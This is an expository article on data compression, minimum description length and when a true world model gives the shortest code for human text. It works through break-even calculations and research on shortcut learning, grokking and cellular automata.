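# When a true model of the world is the cheapest way to predict human text: data frequency and model capacity

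## Why might predicting text reward a true model of the world?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point in a document. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, mostly written by people. The loss is a penalty that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to reduce the average loss.

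The training documents contain mistakes, myths and lies, and predicting a false sentence lowers the loss as much as predicting a true one. Yet models trained this way answer many questions correctly. One explanation is that a single correct account of how the world works may take fewer bits to store than a separate record of everything people have written about it, errors included.

### Prediction and code length

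In information theory, the best possible code uses −log₂ p bits for an event with probability p. An event with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/128 takes 7 bits. Token probabilities multiply along a text, so the code length of a document is the sum of the code lengths of its tokens.

Arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model assigns "A" a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. After "A", the model assigns "I" a probability of 0.6, so the coder keeps 60% of that interval, from 0.09 to 0.36. At the end of the string, it writes a binary number that identifies the final interval. The width of that interval equals the probability of the whole string, and a narrower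 interval takes more binary digits to identify. Anyone with the same model can reverse the steps and recover the text exactly.

The average loss, with logarithms in base 2, is therefore the number of bits per token the model would need to compress the text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that a model with a lower loss on a text can compress it losslessly into fewer bits. Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 32.3% of its original size with gzip, a standard compression program, and to 8.9% with Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters.

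### Two-part codes

The 8.9% leaves out the model, which the receiver also needs. At two bytes per parameter Llama 2 takes up 14 gigabytes, and once Delétang and colleagues counted them, the "compressed" Wikipedia came to 1,408.9% of its original size. A description that first states a model and then states the data with the model's help is a two-part code. For a model H and data D its length is

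L(H) + L(D|H), where L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model itself. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) proposed choosing the model that gives the shortest total description of the observed data. This became the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Peter Grünwald gave a detailed account of it in a 2007 book, and *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarizes it as the idea that the best explanation of some data is its shortest description.

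Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a table that lists the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. Instead of copying out every time in full, one could write down the few coefficients of the polynomial that expresses Newton's law, the heights, and the small difference between each measured time and the predicted one. For a long table, this is much shorter. A straight line would be shorter to state than Newton's law but would leave larger differences to record. A polynomial with as many coefficients as the table has rows would fit every point but would not shorten the description.

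This doesn't carry over directly to language models, because ordinary training minimises only L(D|H) and doesn't count the bits needed to describe the weights. Model complexity is still loosely limited, since developers fix the number of parameters in advance and neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) goes further and treats a network in training as if it minimised the two-part sum. The description length can also be measured differently. In prequential coding, the sender transmits the training script instead of the weights, and the receiver trains an identical model as the text arrives. The early text needs long codes because the model is still learning, but by this measure large networks compress text much better than the Llama figure suggests.

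The other difficulty is that a model's length depends on the language used to describe it. Grünwald explains that for any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs for the same data differ in length by at most a constant. That constant is negligible with enough data, but with little data it can determine which model is chosen. For a neural network, the "language" is whatever its architecture and training make easy to represent, so whether the true model is short depends on the learner as well as the world.

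### Four ways to predict text that contains errors

A toy collection of text might consist of answers that people have posted to the 8,100 multiplication questions from 10 × 10 to 99 × 99. Each question appears many times, and most of the answers are right.

A predictor could store nothing and assign equal probability to every number the answer might be. The model then takes almost no bits to describe, but there are about 9,700 candidates, so encoding an answer takes about 13 bits each time it appears.

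A model could store the answer people usually write for each question. That takes 8,100 entries of 13 bits, or roughly 105,000 bits, after which the usual answers take almost no additional bits to encode. This catalogue contains no arithmetic, so it stores popular wrong answers in the same way as right ones and doesn't help with 100 × 100.

It could hold a true model, here the procedure for long multiplication, plus a list of exceptions. Assume the procedure takes 5,000 bits. An exception is a question on which people's usual answer differs from the procedure's. Each exception takes more bits than a catalogue entry because it must specify the question (13 bits) as well as the answer (another 13). A hundred exceptions add 2,600 bits, for a total of 7,600, compared with 105,000 for the catalogue.

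Neither the catalogue nor the list of exceptions covers the occasional slip, where one person gets wrong what most people get right. Suppose the predictor gives the usual answer a probability of 95% and spreads the other 5% evenly over the alternatives. A usual answer then takes 0.07 bits to encode, and a slip takes between 17 and 18. But some slips have a pattern. A person who forgets to carry when multiplying will write 182 for 12 × 16 instead of 192, and will make the same mistake in other problems. A predictor that has a true model, plus a model of who errs and how, can give 182 a high probability when a speaker cue in the text suggests that the author drops carries. The slip might then take only a bit or two to encode. The extra rule is also short, because it is the correct procedure with one step missing.

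### The argument and its holders

The argument depends on multiplication being a typical case. Millions of documents draw on the same arithmetic, geography and physics, so a predictor can store these once and reuse them, while a list of what people say grows with every new question. On this view, the shortest description of human text contains a true model of the world and records errors as exceptions or as facts about the people who make them.

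Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. He reasoned that compressing the statistics of text requires understanding what in the world creates them.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) discusses errors in text. (GPTs are OpenAI's language models.) An imitator asked for nonsense words can make up its own, but a predictor has to identify the ones a particular person will produce, which takes knowledge of that person. A person can predict your mistakes, or act them out in playing you, without being prone to them. He adds that much text records things its authors did not make up, such as the results section of a scientific paper. Text can also be far harder to predict than to write. Anyone can multiply two primes and write the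 product followed by its factors, but predicting the factors from the product requires factoring it. He therefore sees no reason why a predictor's ability should be limited to that of the people who wrote the text.

That argument concerns what the training task would reward in the limit, and is a weaker guide to what a finite network will contain. Predicting one person's random slip might take a vast amount of knowledge and would reduce the loss by about 17 bits, once. A network with limited capacity lowers its loss much further by storing something that comes up every day. It is therefore worth modelling the regularities in human error, but probably not most of the noise.

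Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model of people and a computer answering questions. Three of the five mechanisms he derives bear on truth. When people's answers differ, a model that gives the average answer does better than the average person, because the error of the average is never larger than the average of the errors. People also tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer to a question about insects will sound like an entomologist. Finally, a model may start with better assumptions than its sources, and so find a cycle in astronomical records that none of the people who kept them had noticed.

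Each mechanism has a limit. Averaging only cancels mistakes that differ from writer to writer, so shared mistakes remain. Specialisation fails where the people who write most about a subject know least about it. Cunningham gives the example of astrology, where GPT-4, asked about the character of Virgos, listed their traits as if they were fact. A model's better assumptions may not show in its answers, because even a predictor with a true model of the world reproduces an error wherever it predicts that the text will contain one. Cunningham compares a question about where Venus will be on 16 June with an unfinished sentence reporting where observers saw Venus on that date. If the writers' astronomy is wrong and the model's is right, he expects the model to give the writers' answer to the question but to complete the report correctly.

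*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) gives the most exact statement of when the argument should fail. Suppose a body of text gives every problem twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. A shortest description has to cover both. If the wrong answers are random errors that nobody could predict from the question, each one needs its own stored entry, and the correct rule is far shorter than the collection of mistakes. If the errors are coherent, all produced by one consistent false rule, that rule may be as short as the true one, and code length gives no reason to prefer either. Krestnikov built two experiments to detect compression but concluded that both had measured something else, so he keeps compression as a motivation for the work and does not claim it as the mechanism.

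Grünwald describes the minimum description length (MDL) principle as a strategy for learning from limited data, and a sensible one even when the process behind the data is enormously complicated. He does not take it to mean that simple models are more likely to be true. Any link between a model's shortness and its truth must therefore come from the subject matter. The subject must have rules that generate many correct answers, and people must write those answers down often enough.

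### Derivable and arbitrary facts

Some facts can't be worked out from general rules. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contrasts the statement that 572 is less than 120,523 with a report of what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday. The first is a derivable fact, because a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without ever having seen that comparison. The second is an arbitrary fact, which doesn't follow from any others, so a model either stores it or guesses.

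Truth saves no space when facts are arbitrary. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits to store (log₂ 365), whether or not it is correct. A true model of the world doesn't reduce that number, so the most useful date to store for predicting text is the one that appears most often in it. That date is usually the true one, but only because people usually copy birthdays correctly.

A model is less likely to get a birthday right if it appears in the training text only once or never. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model with only next-token training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Kalai and Vempala find no comparable statistical reason for errors on facts that follow from learnable rules. Many other facts can be partly inferred. Nobody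 can derive a physicist's exact year of birth, but knowing that she published a paper in 1905 rules out most years, and a model that can make that inference needs fewer bits to specify the right one.

### What the argument needs

Even for derivable facts, the true model gives the shortest description of the text only if it answers more than some break-even number of different questions, because the model itself takes space to encode. If the text repeats one question and its answer a million times, storing the answer once takes less space than encoding a theory to derive it.

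The network also needs enough capacity, meaning room in its weights for information about the training text. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the network as the first part of a two-part code, with a cap on that part's length. The second part encodes the text using the network. Under the cap, it is best to store the patterns that recur most, beginning with grammar, then common knowledge, then rarer knowledge. Whatever does not fit must be encoded in full in the second part each time it occurs. This applies equally to rare exceptions and rare truths.

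There also has to be enough data on the topic. A training set of trillions of words may contain only a handful of documents about a minor language or an obscure disease. The rules of such a topic can take more bits to encode than they would save over so little text, in which case a cruder guess, perhaps borrowed from a better-documented related topic, gives the shorter code. Marty and colleagues predict the same order within a single task. A model should use a short, inaccurate rule while examples are few, then a longer, more accurate one when there are enough examples for the bits it saves to outweigh its extra length.

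## How many different questions must a true model answer before it costs less than a list?

How much data a longer, more accurate model needs before it gives the shorter total code depends on how much longer the model is and how many bits it saves per example.

### The break-even point

Suppose a model p takes L(p) bits to describe, and the text contains N examples. Even a perfect predictor spends some bits on each example, because part of the text is unpredictable. Call that amount H. Let d(p) be the excess, meaning the further bits per example that p spends on average because its probabilities differ from the true ones. Marty and colleagues write the expected length of the two-part code as

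L(p) + N × (H + d(p)).

H is the same for every model, so it drops out of any comparison. What remains is a straight line that starts at L(p) and climbs by d(p) with each example. A crude model starts low and climbs steeply, while an accurate one starts high and climbs slowly. For a cheap model A and a costlier, more accurate model B, the lines cross at

N* = (L(B) − L(A)) / (d(A) − d(B)).

A gives the shorter total until the number of examples reaches N*, after which B does. N* doubles if the difference in length between the two models doubles or if the saving per example halves. This describes an ideal compressor, and experiments are needed to find out whether real networks switch at the same point.

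If B predicts no better than A, the denominator is zero and no amount of data makes up for B's extra size. This is the case for arbitrary facts. Blier and Ollivier (2018) show by a counting argument in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that there are so few short programs that fewer than one in a thousand random sequences of labels has a description more than about 11 bits shorter than the plain list. They also trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels, using a method that counts the bits held in the weights. The code length settled at the same level as random guessing, and the weights held no information about the labels.

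### A theory with exceptions

In this example, every question in a subject has 128 possible answers, so storing one answer takes log₂ 128 = 7 bits. A theory of the subject takes 10,000 bits to state. We also assume that the text gives one consistent answer to each question, right or wrong. Real training text often breaks this assumption because, as Krestnikov notes, documents contradict each other on the same question.

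If the theory reproduced every answer in the text, it would save 7 bits per question and match the list's total length at 10,000 / 7, or about 1,429 questions. If people's usual answer differs from the theory's on 10% of questions, the code also has to mark those questions as exceptions and store the answers people give.

In the multiplication example, each exception carried its own 13-bit question number. It is cheaper to mark all the exceptions together. *What is Normal, What is Strange, and What is Missing* (2020) does this for knowledge graphs, which are databases that record facts as links between things. Its code first gives the number of exceptions to a rule, and then identifies which selection of that size is the right one. Selecting k questions out of n takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible selections. For the 100 exceptions among 8,100 multiplication questions, that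 comes to just under 800 bits instead of 1,300. When n is large and a fraction e of the questions are exceptions, the cost of marking them approaches

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits per question, averaged over all questions. At e = 0.1 this is 0.469 bits. Storing the exceptional answers adds 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 bits. For Q questions, the theory with its exceptions takes 10,000 + 1.169Q bits, and the catalogue takes 7Q. The theory saves 5.83 bits per question and breaks even at about 1,715 questions.

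| Share of questions that are exceptions | Marking them (bits per question) | Storing them (bits per question) | Saving over the catalogue (bits per question) | Break-even point (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 7.00 | 1,429 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.7 | 5.83 | 1,715 |
| 40% | 0.971 | 2.8 | 3.23 | about 3,100 |
| 70% | 0.881 | 4.9 | 1.22 | about 8,200 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 6.3 | 0.23 | about 43,000 |

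If people's answers differ from the true theory's on 40% of questions rather than 10%, the theory must cover slightly less than twice as many questions before it gives a shorter code than a list. Even a theory that disagrees with people on 70% of questions eventually shortens the code, because it matches their answer 30% of the time, while a blind guess would match less than 1% of the time. This assumes that these disagreements have no pattern. If a single false rule produces them, a model could encode that rule instead, and the resulting code may be shorter than the true theory's.

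Past the break-even point, the model still gives the popular wrong answer to each exception, so the theory changes its answers only on questions that don't appear in the text.

### Mentions and distinct questions

A text can reach the same N with a few questions repeated many times or with many questions that each appear once. These have different effects, but the formula doesn't distinguish them if N is just the number of sentences.

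Suppose each of Q questions appears m times. A predictor that guesses blindly uses 7 bits per mention, or 7m bits per question. A catalogue entry takes 7 bits once, and later mentions take almost none. The entry therefore saves 7 × (m − 1) bits, which is zero for a question that appears once and 7 bits for one that appears twice.

However, repetition does not give the theory an advantage over the catalogue. Once a model has either one, encoding further mentions adds almost nothing to the code length. That length is 7Q for the catalogue and 10,000 + 1.169Q for the theory, and neither depends on m.

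| Text | Blind guessing (bits) | Catalogue (bits) | Theory with exceptions (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, 10 mentions each | 35,000 | 3,500 | 10,585 |
| 500 questions, 1,000 mentions each | 3,500,000 | 3,500 | 10,585 |
| 5,000 questions, 1 mention each | 35,000 | 35,000 | 15,845 |
| 5,000 questions, 10 mentions each | 350,000 | 35,000 | 15,845 |

A text that mentions 500 questions 10 times each has 5,000 answers to predict, as does a text that mentions 5,000 questions once each, and blind guessing takes the same number of bits on both. With 500 questions, the catalogue is a third the length of the theory, and this remains true when each question is repeated a hundred times as often. With 5,000 questions, the theory takes less than half as many bits as the catalogue.

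When each question appears only once, the catalogue is no shorter than blind guessing, because it only moves the same 7 bits per answer from the second part of the code to the first. The theory still saves more than 19,000 bits. So if a text never repeats a question, a compressor gains nothing by memorising single answers, but it can shorten the code by storing the theory that generates them.

Covering enough different questions can take a lot of text. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) discusses a task with n separate concepts, where each example shows one at random and the learner must see them all before it can generalise. This takes about n log n examples on average, or about 520 for 100 concepts, because later examples mostly repeat concepts the learner has already seen. The paper also shows that if a rule applies to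 only a small fraction of the data, its average saving per example is that fraction of the bits it saves where it applies. If one sentence in a million raises a new question that the theory answers, covering the 1,715 questions in the worked example takes about 1.7 billion sentences.

### What does a model cost a network?

The 10,000 bits in the example were an assumption. For a neural network, someone has to measure how many bits it takes to describe the model, and different methods give very different results.

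The crudest way to measure a model's size is to count its stored parameters. At 32 bits each, a million parameters take 32 million bits. Blier and Ollivier compare this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, whose 50,000 training labels take only 166,000 bits without a model. Even a perfect classifier saves just 3.3 bits per label, so by this measure the network would need nearly 10 million labelled photographs to save as many bits as its parameters take.

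But the stored size is the same before and after training, so it can't measure what the network has learned. Prequential coding avoids this problem. The sender and receiver train identical networks as the data arrives, and the sender encodes each new batch of labels with the network trained on the labels sent so far. If pᵢ₋₁ is the network trained on the first i − 1 examples, the total code length is the sum of −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ) over all labels yᵢ. The receiver finishes with both the labels and the trained network.

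Blier and Ollivier used this method to encode the 60,000 labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in 4,100 bits, compared with 199,000 for blind guessing. The CIFAR-10 labels took 45,300 bits.

To estimate the model's share of the total, they subtract the length of the same labels under the final network, p_N:

model cost ≈ Σᵢ [−log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ) + log₂ p_N(yᵢ)].

This is the extra loss the network accumulates while it is learning. On a graph of loss against number of examples, it is the area between the curve and its final level. If a learner in the worked example guesses blindly for 1,715 questions and then suddenly grasps the theory, it has used 5.83 unnecessary bits on each of those questions, or about 10,000 in total. By this measure, a theory is complex if it takes many examples to learn, and Marty and colleagues accordingly describe a simple model as one that a network learns quickly.

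Actual learning curves are less tidy. One of Blier and Ollivier's image networks predicted the next CIFAR-10 labels better than blind guessing after about 1,000 images, but its total code didn't become shorter than that of blind guessing until 5,000. Its earliest versions had overfitted and done worse than chance, and later versions had to make up for the extra code length. Blier and Ollivier reduced the delay by switching between models as the data came in.

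This extra loss is not obviously a true description length, because a prequential code encodes only labels, not weights. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, call the subtraction a heuristic. Each of the two lengths is an upper bound on the shortest possible one, so subtracting one from the other need not give an upper bound. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, have since justified part of the idea. They prove that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected extra loss is at least the description length of its weights, under a code based on the weights that the training procedure tends to produce. Text is a harder case, because even a very good language model remains uncertain about most next words.

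Another drawback of the full prequential code for language models is that it must reproduce the exact training text, including everything unpredictable in it. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found that for networks with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens, this code was longer than the parameters stored at 32 bits each. Their alternative uses two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher trains on real text. The student generates batches of text from a random seed shared with the receiver, who can therefore generate the same batches. The sender picks one batch by a rule that makes the choice statistically equivalent to a sample from the teacher, and sends only its position in the sequence. The student trains on that batch and the process repeats. The message is very short when the student and teacher already agree.

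This code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential one. For language models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes good use of a fixed computing budget, the code was roughly 1 bit per parameter. Larger networks also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. These figures are for the student, which only approximates the teacher, and they are probably too high, because the code keeps growing even when the network forgets things it learned earlier. A break-even point calculated from stored parameters, or from the full prequential code, would therefore be much too high.

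### Earlier learning makes the next theory cheaper

A model that already holds part of a theory needs extra bits only for the rest. If 9,000 of the 10,000 bits in the worked example describe arithmetic and logic the model has already learned from other subjects, the new theory adds only 1,000 bits and becomes shorter than the list at 172 questions instead of 1,715. Marty and colleagues suggest this as one reason why pretraining helps. A network that has learned structure from varied data can adopt a complex solution after fewer examples of the new task.

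*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, normally adjusts all of a network's weights. Here it adjusted only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random mapping turned into changes to the whole network. Starting from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, about 200 numbers were enough to represent the task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. Those numbers take up less than a kilobyte, not counting RoBERTa itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) similarly found that labelling tasks needed shorter codes on top of a trained network than on top of a randomly initialised one.

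*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) applied the random-recipe method to a pretrained model with 4.4 million parameters, training it to judge the sentiment of sentences. Training succeeded once the length of the list of numbers passed a fairly sharp threshold, which is broadly consistent with the earlier result. The paper cautions against extending results from one small model on one task to large language models.

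In the extreme case, the model already contains the theory and only has to infer that it applies. Donoway and colleagues call this eliciting a capability, as opposed to teaching one. Suppose a model contains 128 candidate rules, and each gives a different answer to a certain question. A single 7-bit answer identifies the right rule, and by the second question, using the rule takes fewer total bits than listing the answers.

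Earlier learning also reduces the number of additional bits a model needs for false theories. Astrology uses the same planets and calendar as astronomy, so a model that has learned astronomy needs fewer additional bits for astrology. The savings may still be greater overall for true theories, since chemistry, geology and engineering all draw on the same physics, while unrelated myths have less in common. But that depends on the subjects people write about, and the break-even formula does not guarantee it.

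### Does the answer depend on the description language?

A theory's length depends on the description language, so a false rival would be short in a language that had a single word for it. Grünwald accepts that this is a problem for two-part codes.

Switching from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a constant number of bits to a description, but that constant can change the break-even point. If stating the theory in a less convenient language takes 20,000 extra bits, and the catalogue's length stays the same, the break-even point rises from 1,715 to about 5,145 questions. The theory is still shorter beyond that point because it saves as many bits per question as before. But if people only ever ask 3,000 questions about the subject, the theory is shorter in the first language and the catalogue is shorter in the second.

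Grünwald himself replies that the code can't be chosen arbitrarily. A newer form of MDL prescribes a particular code for each family of hypotheses, and measures a family's complexity by how many distinguishable patterns it can fit. He illustrates this with Fechner's and Stevens's laws, which both relate the strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels and have two adjustable parameters. When researchers generated small samples from Fechner's law, Stevens's law still fitted better in 67% of them because it is flexible enough to fit more patterns, a difference that doesn't depend on notation.

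This works for well-behaved statistical families, but neural networks usually don't meet the conditions. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) attempts something similar for Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It proves that asymptotically optimal codes exist for them, which would make the arbitrary choice of code matter less. But ordinary training may still not find the short description.

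A rule that is short to write down can also be hard for a network to learn. Finzi and colleagues showed this with elementary cellular automata, in which a row of black and white cells changes step by step and each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so 8 bits are enough to name any of them. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models learned rule 15 almost at once. On rule 54 they improved slowly and learned a great deal of structure. On rule 30 they made no progress, so its output was effectively random to them, although in another experiment a model did learn to predict the rule's results when it ran for only 8 steps. A short rule doesn't help a network that can't carry out the computation the rule requires.

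More data also cannot settle a choice between two rules that predict the training text equally well. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, prove that moving to a broader description language, in which good rules are at most a constant factor longer, changes the guaranteed accuracy on data like the training data by at most a constant factor. But the shortest rule in the new language may be a different one, and it may fail on other data. They compared models that see all their earlier working with models that see only the current subproblem. With enough data, both did well on problems like those in training, but the accuracy of the models that saw all their working collapsed on somewhat longer problems. One possible shortcut was to copy an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer throughout the training data. In the break-even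 formula, such a shortcut and the correct procedure have the same excess bits per example, so the formula favors the shorter one however large N becomes. The correct procedure can be worth its extra length only if the data include questions on which the two give different answers.

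## Do neural networks switch to the general rule when it becomes cheaper?

The break-even formula assumes a compressor that compares all the candidate models and picks the one with the shortest total code. Instead of comparing models, neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps and may settle on a longer solution because it is easier to reach. To test whether networks still switch near the predicted point, researchers have mostly used tasks small enough that they know in advance which rules a network could learn.

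### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their networks classified images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was below 5. The images offered up to three clues. The digit's shape was the real basis for the answer. Its colour was a simpler clue but unreliable, because the images came from two "environments". In the first, digits below 5 were green and the rest were red, and in the second the colours were reversed. The third clue was a watermark, a pattern of 32 pixels down the right-hand edge. Each environment had its own set of patterns, so a network that had memorised them could identify an image's environment and then use the colour to get the answer.

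The first set-up had no watermarks, and three quarters of the images came from the first environment. Colour therefore gave the right answer 75% of the time, and shape gave it every time. In the break-even formula, a predictor that uses colour needs h(0.25) = 0.81 bits for each label, and one that has fully learned the shapes needs none. Suppose the shape rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the colour rule (an invented figure). The shape rule then gives the shorter total description, counting both the rule and the labels, after 1,000 / 0.81, or about 1,230 images. A more accurate shortcut takes more data to displace. If colour were right 90% of the time, it would need only 0.47 bits per label, and the switch would come at about 2,130 images.

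To predict the real switching points, the researchers measured how many bits it takes to encode a model that uses each clue. They shuffled all the other clues across the training images, so that a network could learn only from the remaining one, and added up the extra loss it accumulated while learning. They took the bits per label from that network's loss on ordinary test images. They also counted partly trained networks as candidates, since a rough idea of what digits look like takes fewer bits than the full variety of handwriting. The predicted switching point is the dataset size at which the candidate with the fewest total bits changes from one that uses colour to one that uses shape.

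They then trained new networks on the unshuffled images, at many dataset sizes. To measure which clue each network used, they shuffled one clue at a time across the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The measured switching point is the dataset size at which shuffling the shapes starts to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the colours.

Across all the variations the researchers tried, the predicted and measured switch points had a correlation of 0.976, and most predictions were close to the measured values. For example, when the researchers made the colour clue noisier, the networks stopped using it sooner, as the formula predicts. But the theory wrongly predicts a sudden switch, because each of its candidates uses only one clue. The real networks switched gradually and used both clues for a while.

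The prediction and the measurement are not fully independent, because both come from the same kind of network. Here, the model for a clue takes many bits if the network needs many examples to learn that clue on its own. So the experiment shows that a network's learning curves on separate clues predict which clue it will use when they compete. This is a real finding, since the networks could have stayed with colour, which they picked up first, but it is weaker evidence that training minimises anything like a count of bits.

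In a second set-up, more data eventually moved networks away from the general rule. Half the images came from each environment, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels at random, so shape could predict the label at most 85% of the time. Each environment had 50 watermarks. A network that learned all 100 could combine them with colour to do better than 85%, because the researchers had coloured each digit according to its label after the flip. Reliance on shape rose with the amount of data, peaked at medium sizes and then fell as the networks switched to the watermarks. The switch came later when there were more watermarks to learn.

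Networks thus used the shortcut when the amount of data was below one threshold, and dropped the robust rule, which would have worked in any environment, once the data exceeded a higher threshold. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can sometimes keep a network using the robust rule.

The upper limit matters for truth because the flipped labels are errors. The digit's shape indicates the correct answer, but colour and watermark together predict the label as written, including the errors. With enough data, the most economical predictor therefore stopped using shape, the evidence for the correct answer. In text, a cue about who is speaking could similarly lead a model to predict the speaker's mistakes without using evidence about what is true.

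### Grokking and the critical dataset size

Evidence that networks can switch from a memorised list to a rule goes back to 2021, when researchers reported an effect they named grokking. A small network learned its training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, it began to get the new ones right.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for this in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Their main task was addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 20 gives 7 because the count returns to zero after 112. There are 12,769 such sums. They supposed that two kinds of circuit, or internal mechanism, can fit the training examples. A memorising circuit stores the answers, and a generalising circuit computes them.

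In both the memorising and the generalising circuit, the ordinary loss favours larger logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities, because larger scores give correct answers higher probabilities. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, pushes the weights down. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. The network learns the memorising circuit first because it is quicker to learn. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, training can then reduce the sum of the loss and the penalty further by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising circuit.

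The memorising circuit has to store each new training example, while the generalising circuit already handles it. The memorising circuit therefore becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, and there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient.

To check this, Varma and colleagues isolated each circuit. Networks trained on random answers could only memorise, and networks trained on large sets of correct sums relied almost entirely on the known algorithm for modular addition. To produce logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the generalising networks needed weights of the same size however large the dataset was.

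The theory also predicted a previously unreported effect, which the researchers named ungrokking. They trained a network on all the sums until it was perfect and then continued training on a subset. When the subset was smaller than the critical size, accuracy on the other sums collapsed to near zero, even though the network had already learned the rule and the subset contained nothing new or wrong. The drop was sharp and occurred at the same subset size regardless of the strength of the weight decay, as the theory had predicted. They found the same pattern on several other tasks.

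According to the theory, a network trained on close to the critical number of examples could end up with a mixture of the two circuits and get only some of the new sums right. Varma and colleagues looked for this "semi-grokking" in 200 runs, with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples. At least six runs showed it clearly, and one of these levelled off at 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time before generalising fully.

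Efficiency here is measured by parameter norm, the overall size of the weights, not by bits. A weight of 100 adds 10,000 times as much to the penalty as a weight of 1, though it takes only a few more bits to write down. The break-even argument still applies, because each entry added to a list increases the norm needed to store it, while the norm needed for a rule stays the same. Ungrokking is good evidence for this, since the same network returns to memorizing when the list gets shorter.

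The main gap in the theory, which Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that grokking also happens without weight decay, although it takes longer. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect to weight decay, but they did not test this.

### Rules that are cheap but slow to learn

In grokking, the network eventually reaches the more efficient solution. More recent work shows that which solution it learns first depends on how quickly each can be learned, as well as how efficient each is.

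Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, using half of all possible questions. With 113 as the prime, a list of the training answers takes about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter, so a network with about 55,000 parameters should be able to store the list. Even networks with more capacity than they needed to store the answers learned the general rule directly, with no memorising phase.

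They propose that this is a race between generalising and memorising. They timed how long each network took to generalise, and how long the same network took to memorise random answers with the same information content. Small networks generalised faster than they memorised. Larger networks did both faster, but memorising sped up more, and beyond a certain size it was the faster of the two. The size at which the two times were equal tracked the size at which grokking began, though with a consistent offset.

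The time needed to memorise depended mainly on how much of the network's capacity the list would fill. By their fitted formula, a list that fills 5% of capacity takes about 21 passes through the data, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. They extended their formulas to larger primes, which give larger datasets, and predicted that no network of any size would reliably memorise first for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, no size they tested memorised first in all ten runs. A large dataset therefore favours the rule, because a long list takes up a lot of capacity and is slow to learn.

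Some rules take few bits to state, but networks hardly ever find them. The cellular automata in the previous section are an example, since 8 bits are enough to specify any of them. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, So, Lee and No (2026) trained transformers to predict eight successive rows of cells under three such rules. The networks learned rule 110 quickly. They also learned rule 90, but took longer on larger datasets. They rarely generalised on rule 150 within the training budget.

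So and colleagues explain the difference by how much a network gains from knowing part of the rule. Each new cell depends on at most three cells in the row above. The table shows the maximum information, in bits, that a predictor can get about the new cell from a limited number of those cells when the starting cells are random.

| Rule | No cells | One cell | Two cells | Three cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
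| 110 | 0.046 | 0.094 | 0.750 | 1 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under rule 110, even a crude guess is slightly better than chance, and each improvement lowers the loss a little more. But under rule 150, a predictor does no better than chance until it combines all three cells correctly, so gradient descent gets little signal about how to improve.

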